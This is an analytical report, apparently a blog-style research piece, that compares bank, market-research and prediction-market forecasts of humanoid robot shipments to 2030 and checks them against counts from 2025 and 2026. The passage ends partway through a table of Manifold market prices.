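The bank summarises this as growth of 86% a year from 2025 to 2035. Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, applies the same rate to the years 2026 to 2030. The average doesn't show how much of the growth comes early. Shipments multiply more than fourteenfold between 2025 and 2027, then only about fourfold in the three years to 2030.

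The bank's forecast of 90,000 robots in 2026 is already out of reach, since makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. Shipments are on course for about 54,000 in 2026. If they then grew by the bank's own multipliers for later years, they would reach about 720,000 in 2030 instead of 1.2 million. To get back on the original path in 2027, shipments would have to rise more than fivefold in one year.

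Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) records that the bank had already raised its forecast for 2030 from 400,000 to one million by April 2025.

### The cost of parts

Falling costs are central to Bank of America's argument. It estimated that the parts for a typical humanoid would cost about $35,000 by the end of 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. These bill-of-materials figures exclude assembly, software development and the maker's profit.

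The estimate is for a specific design built mostly from Chinese parts. The robot has 16 rotary actuators, motor units that turn joints such as the shoulder and elbow, and 14 linear actuators, which push and pull in the arms and legs. The rotary actuators use harmonic reducers, and the linear ones use planetary roller screws, precision parts that convert a motor's rotation into straight movement. The robot also has one depth camera, one laser scanner and fairly simple hands.

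A fall from $35,000 to $17,000 in five years is about 14% a year. Morgan Stanley had earlier assumed 11% a year, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list*. At that rate, the same robot's parts would cost $19,500 in 2030, so the two banks do not differ much on costs.

Bank of America credits the fall to larger production runs and better component design. Larger runs reduce costs because suppliers can spread the price of machinery over more parts and automate more of the work. The bank publishes no formula for this, but its figures fit a simple curve:

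C(N) = $35,000 × (N / 20,000)^(−0.18)

where N is the number of robots shipped in a year and C is the cost of the parts for one robot. On this curve, each doubling of shipments lowers the cost by about 12%. The curve attributes the whole saving to volume, so it probably overstates the effect.

The curve can also be used to estimate costs if sales disappoint. If shipments in 2030 were 256,000, which was Goldman's forecast until August, a robot's parts would cost about $22,000. That is roughly $5,000 more than Bank of America expects, with shipments almost 80% below its forecast. Costs would fall substantially under almost any of the bank forecasts, so a low cost of parts in 2030 would not be good evidence that shipments had reached a million.

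Cheaper robots attract more buyers, whose purchases lower costs further, but some customers must first pay the higher early prices. So far, those customers have been performers, laboratories and government data centres. Their purchases help to lower the cost of motors and gearboxes whether or not the robots do useful work.

#### What the $17,000 robot leaves out

The bank expects actuators to account for 51% of the cost of parts in 2030, hands for 19% and the control system for 10%. That puts the control system at $1,700 of the $17,000 total, but Goldman's Eric Sheridan estimates that the chips alone cost $3,000 to $6,000 or more per robot. At his prices, the total would be about $18,000 to $21,000. A robot that runs its AI models elsewhere or only performs fixed routines could use cheaper chips.

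The hands are another reason for caution. In the design behind the $35,000 estimate, each hand has six degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), compared with 27 in a human hand. Bank of America estimates that such a hand can do 60 to 70% of what a human hand can. Some assembly and household work will probably need better hands, which would offset part of the savings. The cost curve tracks roughly the same robot over time, while the shipment forecast assumes that robots become much more capable.

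Robots built outside China cost far more. In *Humanoids* (2025), Morgan Stanley estimated that a humanoid in rich countries cost about $200,000 in 2024 and would still cost about $150,000 by 2028. Bank of America's world forecast therefore depends on either Chinese robots selling widely abroad or makers elsewhere buying Chinese parts.

### The demand behind the million

Bank of America expects demand to come from employers who cannot find enough workers. Its analysts cite ageing populations, rising wages and high staff turnover, and argue that robots could be worth buying before they match human abilities. Robot makers can also use factories and suppliers that already serve the electric car industry.

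The bank's 2025 paper divides adoption into three stages. From 2025 to 2027, factories and warehouses use small batches of robots to move materials, sort and assemble parts, and check quality. From 2028 to 2034, robots spread to schools, business services and less orderly workplaces, and shipments pass one million a year. Mass sales to households begin around 2035, so the 1.2 million robots forecast for 2030 would go almost entirely to businesses and institutions.

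Bank of America's yearly forecasts do not fit its first stage well. They add up to 400,000 robots from 2025 to 2027, which is a lot for small batches while companies are still training the robots. The bank also cites a Counterpoint projection that 72% of installations in 2027 will be in logistics, car-making and other manufacturing. That share of the bank's 2027 forecast is about 209,000 robots. By Counterpoint's figures, factories and warehouses took only about 4,000 in the first half of 2026.

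Bank of America's 2026 paper acknowledges most of the obstacles, including high prices, expensive repairs, short battery life, unfinished safety standards and machines too fragile to run around the clock. It also notes that robots still struggle with varied, unstructured tasks. But the bank gives no lower forecast in case these problems last longer than expected, so its forecast of 1.2 million is best read as assuming that most of them are solved by about 2028.

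### China's suppliers and the Chinese state

Both forecasts depend on China's supply chain. Morgan Stanley found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries, and nearly every robot developer in the world needs critical parts from China or elsewhere in Asia. Chinese makers can therefore change a design and get new parts quickly, and they benefit first when a supplier lowers its prices.

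The state has mostly helped companies produce robots. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes humanoids, among other technologies, Fortune reported. The central government has told local authorities to offer start-ups cheap land and offices, and has pushed banks to lend to them on easy terms. This support lowers costs and keeps more makers in business, but it does not give customers a reason to buy.

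In 2025 Morgan Stanley's analysts noted this imbalance and thought China would soon encourage adoption as well, perhaps by subsidising buyers, according to Ma in the *South China Morning Post*. State Grid's order can be one form of encouragement, since the government owns State Grid. Beijing has also launched a national training programme to prepare robots for real tasks in factories, warehouses and hospitals. Government-funded data centres already buy robots in large numbers too.

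State purchases could sustain Chinese shipments for several years while private buyers hesitate. That makes Morgan Stanley's forecast more secure, at least until 2028 or so, than one that relies on robots paying for themselves. But state purchases can end abruptly once the data centres have enough robots or local governments run short of money. At about $34,000 each, 446,000 robots a year would cost $15 billion, so private companies would almost certainly have to buy most of them.

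The same policies can lead to too many factories. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley's analysts warned of excessive competition in the near term and overcapacity in the long term, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had cautioned in November 2025 that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that near-identical products could flood the market.

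Overcapacity could raise shipments at first, because makers with idle factories cut prices and cheaper robots sell in larger numbers. Later, some of those makers fail, and buyers may hesitate to order from companies that might not survive to repair the robots. Planned capacity in China is therefore a poor basis for forecasting sales.

Analysts at Bank of America also name foreign supplies as a risk. American companies dominate the market for the processors in humanoid robots, and Chinese makers could struggle to mass-produce robots without access to these processors. A few European and Japanese companies make most of the grinding machines needed for precision screws and reducers. A shortage of these machines would slow the expansion of parts factories and therefore the fall in costs.

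### UBS and Deutsche Bank

UBS was much more cautious about 2026. In February it forecast 30,000 robots in its base case, 35,000 in its bull case and 40,000 in its blue-sky case, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors*. By Counterpoint's count, shipments passed the base case during the third quarter and were within 2,000 of the blue-sky case by the end of September. At the third quarter's pace, they would have passed 40,000 in the first half of October.

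UBS's forecast was too low because it assumed too little growth. Its count for 2025, 18,600, was the highest of the main counts, but its base case assumed growth of 61%, and even its blue-sky case assumed only 115%. UBS thought shipments might beat the base case if AI improved faster or customers reported good results. Shipments did beat it, but most of the robots still went to entertainment, research and data collection, so UBS was largely right that few would do useful work on their own.

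Deutsche Bank published its revised forecast in mid-June, a week before Morgan Stanley. Wallstreetcn's *德银大幅上调人形机器人出货预测* (2026) reports that the bank's analyst Iris Zheng now expects nearly 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and about 700,000 in 2030. Zheng expects China's shipments to roughly double in 2026, to about 40,000.

Zheng's reasons concern sales more than the robots' abilities. Prices have fallen, leading makers are competing aggressively for market share, and many are expanding before they list on the stock market. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to show rapid growth, so some of the discounts and expansion may end after the listing. Zheng also cites Tesla's plans for mass production, although she expects American shipments to rise only gradually.

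| | Morgan Stanley | Deutsche Bank | Bank of America | UBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | China | World | World | World |
| Date of forecast | June 2026 | June 2026 | March 2026 | February 2026 |
| Shipments in 2026 | 50,000 | nearly 50,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Shipments in 2030 | 446,000 | about 700,000 | 1.2 million | – |
| Average annual multiplier, 2026 to 2030 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | – |

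Deutsche Bank and Bank of America expect almost the same growth rate after 2026. Their 2030 forecasts differ by 500,000 robots mainly because Bank of America started from 90,000 in 2026, which now looks far too high. Deutsche Bank started from a number close to the likely 2026 total, so its forecast of 700,000 is a better estimate of what this growth rate would produce.

The banks' mid-century forecasts do little to narrow the range for 2030. Deutsche Bank expects shipments of seven million a year in 2050, a level Bank of America expects in 2034. Morgan Stanley forecasts a billion robots in use by 2050, and Bank of America three billion by 2060. Morgan Stanley's figure for China in 2050 was 302.3 million in both May 2025 and May 2026, although the bank doubled its 2026 forecast in between. Bank of America's three billion comes from assumptions about the final state of the market, such as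 robots replacing half of all service workers and 0.7 robots per household. The world could reach that state by 2060 whether makers ship 100,000 robots in 2030 or a million.

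## Market research firms and their later takeoff

Market research firms mostly expect fewer humanoid robots in 2030 than the banks do. IDC, Smart Analytics Global (SAG) and Omdia forecast about half a million a year, compared with 700,000 from Deutsche Bank, 890,000 from Goldman Sachs and 1.2 million from Bank of America. Interact Analysis, which specialises in factory and warehouse automation, is much more cautious and expects large-scale commercial use to begin only in 2032 or later.

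Several research firms published forecasts in 2024 and 2025 that proved far too low, mostly because the firms overlooked customers who wanted robots for something other than labour.

### Interact Analysis: working robots after 2032

Interact Analysis forecasts shipments of more than 700,000 robots in 2035 in a May press release, *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Its fuller account from June, *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026), specifies that this number covers only shipments "for real-world applications", which excludes robots for academic research, entertainment, and robot training and data collection.

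By the firm's count, those uses accounted for about 90% of the more than 20,000 robots built in 2025. The other 2,000 or so went mostly to small trials that depended on government subsidies or on business ties between the customer and the robot maker.

Total shipments in 2035 would therefore be higher than 700,000. Interact Analysis expects real-world applications to be the dominant segment by then. If that means more than half of shipments, the total would be below 1.4 million, while Goldman Sachs now forecasts 6.5 million. The two firms hardly disagree about price. Interact's revenue forecast of about $15 billion implies at most $21,400 per robot, and Goldman's implies about $21,300. Interact expects lower sales because it doubts that robots will soon be good enough for customers to buy so many.

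China would take more than 65% of the working robots in 2035, or at least 455,000. Morgan Stanley expects China to ship about that many in 2030, though its figure covers robots for all uses.

#### The conditions

Interact Analysis's forecast depends on robots working on their own, earning back their price and handling several kinds of task. The firm calls this combination an "impossible triangle" because today's robots do not do all three at once. For instance, a remote operator can get a robot through difficult tasks, but the employer then still pays a worker.

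Even so, the firm expects remote control to produce the first truly commercial deployments. It makes sense in dangerous workplaces and where an operator in a lower-wage region costs far less than a local employee. Robots that rely on AI would start in jobs where slow work and occasional errors matter little.

The hardware also has to last longer, and makers have to produce it more consistently. Safety standards and insurance are further obstacles. According to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, existing standards cover robots that work inside fenced areas and robot arms that share a bench with people. A humanoid moves around, changes tools and handles many different objects, so its risks are harder to define. Roland Berger expects new standards to take at least two to three years, and says it is unclear who is responsible when an AI-controlled robot causes damage.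 Until that is settled, insurers have little basis for setting premiums.

Safety is also one reason to prefer wheels. A two-legged robot can topple after even a small malfunction, according to The Robot Report's *Despite the hype, Interact Analysis expects humanoid adoption to remain slow* (2025). Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact, now sees wheeled machines as the preferred design for industrial work in the near term, since early customers care more about stable operation than impressive specifications. This preference could raise humanoid counts at IDC and Counterpoint, which include wheeled humanoids, or lower them if customers who give up on legs decide that a single arm on a mobile base is enough.

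Forecasters who see the same obstacles can still reach different numbers. Roland Berger lists nearly the same ones and estimates that software and the supporting industry trail the hardware by three to five years. It expects hardware designs to settle only around 2028 or 2029. Yet its baseline forecast for 2030 is one million robots, and its optimistic forecast is three million. It based these forecasts on modelled costs, projected demand and the speed at which other industries have expanded. For the baseline to come true, buyers would have to order a million robots a year almost as soon as the designs had settled, which would leave little time for the trials that Interact thinks they will need.

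#### The earlier edition

A year earlier, Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robots* (2025) gave an even more cautious baseline of just over 40,000 shipments and $2 billion in revenue in 2032. The analysts judged which jobs a humanoid could do in each country. In US manufacturing, for example, they concluded that robots could directly replace 27% of 15 million workers, or about four million. They estimated a potential market of 25 million robots a year across manufacturing, warehousing, services and households. Baseline shipments in 2032 were less than 0.2% of that potential.

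The firm's research manager, Rueben Scriven, expected high prices and clumsy hands to hold back sales into the 2030s. The analysts also compared humanoids with rapid grocery and parcel delivery, which attracted €5.5 billion of investment in 2021 before most of the companies failed or lost much of their value.

Counterpoint counts more than 38,000 robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, so shipments have almost certainly passed 40,000 by now, six years earlier than forecast. The forecast was too low partly because it started from the number of replaceable jobs, which leaves out robots used to dance at shop openings or train AI models. The forecast of 40,000 in 2032 may prove more accurate for robots that replace workers, although the firm that made it now expects more.

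#### What Interact implies for 2030

Interact Analysis gives no number for 2030 in its announcements, but its other forecasts allow a rough estimate.

Mou (2026), in *Interact Analysis Examines Market Outlook for Gearboxes and Geared Motors*, reported that humanoids brought in $16 million for makers of precision gearboxes in 2024 and five times as much in 2025. Mou expects humanoids to be the second-largest market for these parts by 2030, ahead of mobile robots, which should bring in more than $400 million. Revenue from humanoids would therefore have to grow at least fivefold in five years. Mou put 2025 production at just over 10,000 robots, half of what Interact Analysis later estimated, so fivefold growth would mean at least 50,000 robots in 2030, and more if gearboxes became cheaper.

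Clara Sipes of Interact Analysis expects demand for humanoids' motors and motor controls to grow by an average of 102% a year from 2023 to 2029, or about 68-fold in total. Makers built fewer than 2,000 humanoids in 2024 and presumably no more than that in 2023, so at constant prices her forecast corresponds to fewer than 136,000 robots in 2029.

The firm's forecast for 2035 implies a similar figure for 2030. If shipments of robots for real-world uses grow by the same percentage each year, from 2,000 in 2025 to 700,000 in 2035, they reach about 37,000 in 2030. By then they should have just overtaken shipments of robots for research and development, according to the trade magazine DirectIndustry (2026). Adding the robots for research and entertainment would bring the total to perhaps two or three times 37,000.

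Together these clues suggest total shipments of roughly 100,000 in 2030. That looks too low, because makers are on course to ship more than half that number in 2026. It could still be right if purchases by performers, laboratories and data centres stopped growing and factories were slow to replace them as customers. Interact's forecast for working robots is harder to dismiss. Although Counterpoint's figures show factories and warehouses taking about 4,000 robots in the first half of 2026, more than steady growth from 2,000 would give for the whole year, many of those robots are in trials and will not start a takeoff unless orders follow.

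### Omdia's forecast of 2024

In July 2024, Omdia (2024) forecast that shipments would exceed 10,000 a year by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. The forecast growth rate of 83% a year implies a starting point of about 1,000 robots in 2024. Omdia expected carmakers such as Tesla and Nio to lead adoption, followed by other manufacturers, logistics, shops, restaurants and health care. Its analysts were optimistic about falling costs and better onboard AI, but they warned that most robots were still in trials and that large-scale use was probably a few years away.

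Shipments passed 10,000 in 2025, when Omdia counted 13,000. By the end of September 2026, they had passed 38,000 on Counterpoint's count. Omdia's counts tend to be lower, so its own count probably passed 38,000 a little later in the autumn. Both dates are about four years earlier than forecast.

Omdia's error was mostly about who would buy the robots. Performers, schools, laboratories and data centres bought most of them, and Omdia had named none of these groups among its expected markets. If factories and warehouses keep the 18% share that Counterpoint gave them for the first half of 2026, they will take about 10,000 of the year's likely 54,000 robots. Omdia had expected total shipments to reach about 10,000 by 2027, so its timetable was nearly right for the industrial customers it had in mind.

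The miss is therefore weak evidence that research firms underestimate how soon robots will do useful work. It does show that forecasting total shipments from robots' readiness for work is risky, because people bought many robots that were not ready.

Omdia has since raised its forecasts greatly. In January 2026 it expected 2.6 million shipments in 2035, according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Growth at a constant annual rate from 13,000 in 2025 to that level would give about 184,000 in 2030. Omdia was still using the 13,000 and 2.6 million figures in October, according to *研調：2035年人形機器人年出貨量增至260萬台* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社).

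Omdia now forecasts much steeper growth of 105% a year, from about 15,000 robots in 2025 to more than 1.12 million in 2031, according to IT之家's *Omdia：人形机器人2031年出货量超112万台* (2026). This implies about 545,000 in 2030, fourteen times the 2024 forecast. It is hard to reconcile with the forecast of 2.6 million in 2035, because growth would have to drop from 105% a year to 23% after 2031. The two forecasts also give different counts for 2025, so they probably come from separate models.

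### Half a million robots in 2030

IDC's April forecast for 2030 was nearly the same. It expects shipments to grow by almost 95% a year, from 18,000 in 2025 to more than 510,000 in 2030. Like Interact Analysis, IDC expects wheeled humanoids to do especially well. Their shipments would grow by about 120% a year, or more than fiftyfold by 2030, compared with 28-fold for the whole market.

IDC gives more weight to customers' plans than Interact does. It found that more than 80% of users intended to use robots within three years for jobs such as stacking pallets, picking goods and loading machines. It also found that twice as many users as a year earlier were willing to rent robots or pay for them by subscription. Renting makes it easier to try a robot, because the customer risks a few months' fees instead of the full price, and it also makes it easier to return one.

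At the average growth rate in IDC's forecast, shipments would have been about 35,000 in 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year, so reaching its 2030 forecast now requires slower growth than it did in April.

SAG forecasts 500,000 robots by 2030, up from nearly 60,000 in 2026, or growth of about 70% a year. TechRepublic reports that SAG expects most of the growth to come from factories, warehouses and other controlled workplaces, and does not expect general-purpose household robots to reach a mass market within five years.

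TechRepublic also reports that recent US rules generally deny new foreign-made robots the Federal Communications Commission authorisation they need for import or sale. Models that already have authorisation are unaffected, and the commission can grant conditional approvals. Interact expects the United States to be the second-largest market in 2035, so a lasting restriction would either leave that market to much more expensive American robots or keep it small.

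Counterpoint Research forecasts total shipments only for 2026 in its August release, *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). But it expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, research and data production as the main sources of growth over the next five years.

Claims about what humanoid robots are used for depend heavily on how a firm defines its categories. Omdia puts about 70% of the robots of 2026 in "enterprise" jobs such as customer service, catering and logistics, about 30% in industry, and less than 1% in consumer uses, which include entertainment. IDC attributes 69% of first-half shipments to research, education, performances and data centres. Omdia must be counting most of those robots as enterprise or industrial, so its forecast of more than 755,000 enterprise robots in 2031 could include many that perform or guide visitors.

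Omdia shares Interact's concern about the robots' hands. It considers walking and balance largely solved, but says force sensors in the joints are not enough for human-like handling. Robots also need sensors across the palm and fingertips to detect how hard they are gripping and whether an object is slipping. If such hands remain expensive or fragile, the industrial part of the forecast is the most likely to prove too high.

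### Berg Insight and the wrong starting year

Berg Insight, which studies connected devices, published a forecast in September 2026 that contains a simple error. It expects annual shipments to grow from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, a rate of 63.7% a year, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). The annual multiplier m over n years is

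m = (26,000,000 / 16,000)^(1/n)

Growth over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040 works out to 69.6% a year. The published rate of 63.7% is correct only over 15 years, which means starting in 2025. Berg's forecast for robots' mobile phone subscriptions, in the same release, also starts in 2025.

The shipment counts confirm this. Counterpoint's estimate for 2025 is exactly 16,000. That number is impossible for 2026, since IDC counted more than 19,000 robots in China alone in the first six months of that year, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The mistake changes any 2030 estimate based on the release. Annual growth of 63.7% from 16,000 robots in 2025 gives about 188,000 in 2030, while annual growth of 69.6% from the same number in 2026 gives about 132,000.

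Even the corrected estimate is a weak guide to 2030, because Berg published an average growth rate for the whole period. Growth could be much faster than that in the first few years and slower near 2040.

ABI Research's *The Global Robotics Market Outlook* (2025) forecasts humanoid revenue of $6.54 billion in 2030 at an average price of $38,100. It doesn't state unit numbers, but these figures imply about 172,000 robots. The same calculation gives only about 500 robots for 2025, when even the lowest count from the main trackers was 13,000. ABI had assumed an average price of $135,400 that year, more than five times the average in IDC's figures. It expected entertainment to be the main use for the foreseeable future, but did not expect small Chinese robots to make that use so cheap.

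The Chinese research firm GGII did better on volume, and its forecast for 2025 was nearly right. In April 2025 it predicted sales of 12,400 robots that year, nearly 340,000 in 2030 and more than five million in 2035, according to Tallman Robotics' *By 2035, The Global Market Size Of Humanoid Robots* (2025). But its revenue forecast for 2025 implied a price of about $70,000 per robot, roughly three times IDC's average, which suggests it expected people to buy more expensive kinds of robot than they did.

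The last column of the table gives the average annual multiplier that each forecast needs if makers ship 54,000 robots in 2026.

| Firm | Date of forecast | Shipments in 2025 | Shipments in 2030 | Multiplier needed after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | over 20,000 (built) | roughly 100,000 (implied) | 1.2 |
| ABI Research | July 2025 | about 500 (implied) | 172,000 (implied) | 1.3 |
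| Berg Insight | September 2026 | 16,000 | 188,000 (implied) | 1.4 |
| GGII | April 2025 | 12,400 | nearly 340,000 | 1.6 |
| SAG | August 2026 | – | 500,000 | 1.7 |
| IDC | April 2026 | over 18,000 | over 510,000 | 1.8 |
| Omdia | December 2026 | about 15,000 | 545,000 (implied) | 1.8 |

Shipments are likely to more than triple in 2026, so all seven forecasts allow for a sharp slowdown afterwards. Interact Analysis expects purchases for data collection to rise for a few years and then level off, because better simulation should let companies train robots with fewer physical machines. It also expects demand from research and entertainment to grow more moderately as those markets mature. For shipments to reach half a million in 2030, factories, warehouses and shops would have to start buying in large numbers before demand from these other buyers slows.

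## What Metaculus and Manifold forecasters expect

Metaculus and Manifold let anyone make a prediction and then combine all the predictions into one number. Most of their questions about humanoid robots are on the total number built or sold by some date, or the year in which robots gain a certain ability, so comparing them with forecasts of yearly shipments takes some arithmetic. Manifold's prices imply somewhat over 400,000 shipments in 2030, a little below the forecasts of SAG and IDC. Metaculus users have forecast more household humanoids by the end of 2030 than Bank of America expects for all uses.

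### From many guesses to one number

On Metaculus, each user enters a probability for a yes-or-no question. If the question is about a quantity, the user draws a curve showing how likely each value is. The platform combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the median.

By June 2025, 151 users had estimated the chance that Tesla would build 1,000 humanoids of one model before 2028. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 24%, according to Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end*. Individual forecasts in the comments ranged from 1% to 99.9%. A minority who were confident in Tesla pulled up the mean but had much less effect on the median.

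Manifold works more like a stock market. Users trade shares in an outcome with a play currency called mana, and each share pays a fixed amount if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an outcome is 85% likely will buy shares priced at 74% of the payout, which pushes the price up. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as the probability. Manifold claims its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but its humanoid markets often have fewer than 20 traders. In a market that small, one person can move the price, and nobody gains much by correcting it.

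A question's wording determines which robots count. Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* counts only robots that walk on two legs, have hands that can grip, stand at least 1.25 metres tall and run for an hour without external power. They must also be able to lift a 5 kg box off the floor and carry it ten metres. IDC and Counterpoint include wheeled and very small humanoids, which would fail this test. The $16,000 version of Unitree's G1 would also fail because it comes without hands. But Manifold counts every qualifying robot ever built, whether or not it was sold.

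### Millions of robots for the home

The highest forecast is for the number of humanoids sold before 2031 to do domestic tasks. In November 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 4.7 million, based on 17 forecasters. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance of fewer than 1.6 million and a 25% chance of more than 11.3 million. By October 2025, the median had fallen to 3.47 million, based on 23 forecasters.

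Banks expect humanoids to reach homes last. Fortune (2026), in its account of Bank of America's forecast, calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story". The Australian bank Macquarie expects humanoids to start entering homes in the late 2030s. Goldman Sachs included hardly any household robots in its 2024 forecast for 2030. Bank of America's yearly forecasts from 2025 to 2030 add up to 2.9 million humanoids for all uses, while Goldman's current forecasts for those years add up to about 1.9 million.

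Makers are likely to have shipped about 70,000 humanoids in 2025 and 2026 together. Even if all of them had gone to homes, annual shipments would have to multiply by 2.5 every year for the next four years to bring the total to the Metaculus median of 3.47 million, reaching about 2.1 million in 2030 alone. But the household sales that IDC recorded in early 2026 were of small companion robots, not machines for housework.

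One reason to distrust the figure is that so few people made forecasts. A handful of them can shift the median by a million robots, and it fell by a quarter as the number of forecasters rose from 17 to 23. But a small sample makes an estimate erratic, not necessarily too high, and even the lower quartile of 1.6 million was far above what the banks' timetables allow.

Larger groups give some support to the idea that forecasters are simply more hopeful about household robots than banks are. On Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st*, 640 traders put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49% in December 2025, down from 67% in January, when the question had 560 traders. But a company could develop the robot in 2029 and still need years to build a million.

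Other Metaculus users expected the technology to arrive too late for sales on this scale. In October 2025, the median date that 53 forecasters gave for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with a middle range from April 2029 to June 2038. Both forecasts could be right if families buy millions of unreliable robots before then, perhaps with help from remote operators, but it seems more likely that the two groups disagreed. The people who chose to answer the sales question probably expected faster progress than most. The later date deserves more weight because it comes from more than twice as many forecasters and is closer to the banks' view.

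### A robot under $20,000

Metaculus users have become much more optimistic that, before 2030, a company will sell a general-purpose robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Their forecast was between 42% and 48% in September and October 2025. By July 2026 it had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*.

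The price requirement is easier to meet, since several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the rise mostly reflects what forecasters think about learning. They point to progress in training robots from video and to a model released in April 2026 by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, but note that robots still need human operators to teach them complex tasks. They also list uncertainty about how Metaculus will judge the question as a reason to expect a yes, presumably because a robot that learns a few simple movements from video might be enough.

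A yes would remove one obstacle to mass sales, but the robot could still be too slow or unreliable to be worth $20,000. The 74% is therefore weak evidence about shipments in 2030.

### Tesla's first thousand

Forecasters have been far more sceptical of Tesla than of Chinese makers. In September 2025 they gave China a 95% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of that year and Tesla an 8% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, according to Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end* (2024). Tesla's chance on Metaculus had risen to 18% by 20 October and reached 33% within the next week, although the number of forecasters rose only from 161 to 162. Existing users must have changed their forecasts, and because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, a few of them may have been enough to move the figure.

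The threshold of 1,000 robots is low, since Counterpoint estimates that Tesla built close to 800 in 2025. The harder conditions are that all 1,000 be the same model and do their tasks without a person controlling them. Robots that Tesla keeps for its own factories would count.

In March 2025, 58 traders on Manifold's *Will Tesla sell >$1B of humanoid robots by 2030?* put the chance at 81%. At the $20,000 price that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has suggested, sales of more than $1 billion would mean more than 50,000 robots. Three months later, Metaculus users gave only a 10% chance that Tesla would reach 1,000 by the end of 2027. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because both could be right only if Tesla missed the 2027 target and then expanded very fast. The Manifold traders were probably just more confident in Musk.

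#### Bets with real money

Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, have markets on when Tesla will sell its Optimus robot to the public. In June 2026, the price of Kalshi's contract implied a 17% chance that this would happen before 2027, according to Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?*. The contract's rules include the phrase "Tesla Optimus (or another humanoid robot)". Read literally, the words in parentheses would have made the answer yes already, because the public can buy several Chinese humanoids. Traders evidently took them to mean another robot from Tesla.

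Polymarket's rules are stricter. Tesla must offer a humanoid to consumers through its own shop, with a working checkout or a paid deposit, and robots in its factories or in partner trials don't count, according to Accrue's *Will Tesla release Optimus by...?*. Tesla could therefore build many thousands of robots for its own use, enough for a yes on Metaculus, and Polymarket's market would still resolve to no.

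Little real money was at stake, so traders probably had little incentive to research carefully. By June, 104 traders had exchanged only about $6,000 on Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026, according to Struct. Still, the low price on Kalshi fits Musk's own plans, since Fortune reports that he is aiming for public sales by the end of 2027. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected US consumers to wait even longer, with a median date of May 2029.

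### The Epoch AI questions and expert opinion

In April 2026, Metaculus opened a series of ten robotics questions with Epoch AI. Yann Rivière, who posts on Metaculus as exmateriae, wrote questions for the series and is also an author of Epoch AI's report on how fast robot production could grow. The questions on Rivière's user page, *Questions by exmateriae*, cover subjects from military robots to gearboxes, but not humanoid shipments. Several still bear on them:

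| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| When will a general-purpose robot manage to put up a small house unaided? | August 2032 | 16 |

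The $500 billion in the first forecast is more than three times what Goldman Sachs expects the whole humanoid market to be worth in 2035. But the project could cover every kind of robot, and governments and companies often announce larger sums than they spend. Even if the project began in 2029, new factories might add little to shipments in 2030.

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date for robots that can build a personal computer on their own was 13 August 2030 (*When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*). The task requires placing several parts with millimetre precision. If that date is right, makers will sell most of 2030's robots before robots can do such work, so buyers will need to want them for simpler jobs.

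Moving goods in a warehouse is one of those jobs, and the professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree about how soon humanoids will be ready for it. Nathan Metzger thinks it almost inevitable that several companies will sell competent warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids still experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use too much energy. Rivière sees production as a problem because replacing seven million workers would take a great many robots. Even if each robot replaced one worker, all the humanoids that Bank of America expects makers to ship worldwide by the end of 2030 would replace only about 40% of those workers.

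Unlike on these platforms, the organisers of an expert panel choose who takes part. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent forecasting record. One of its recent surveys covered robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. That definition leaves out physical work, so the date can't be turned into a forecast for humanoids.

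### Reading a distribution from Manifold's ladder

Manifold comes closest to a forecast of robot numbers. It has a ladder of markets that differ only in the number of robots, from 2,000 to two million, all built before 2028. Each price is the chance that the total, N, will be at least that high. The chance that it will fall between two rungs a and b is the difference between their prices:

P(a ≤ N < b) = P(N ≥ a) − P(N ≥ b)

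In June 2025, for example, the market price implied a 66% chance of at least 200,000 robots and a 43% chance of at least 500,000, which leaves a 23% chance of a total between the two.

| Robots built before 2028 | Chance of at least this many | Chance of a total between this rung and the next |
|---|---|---|
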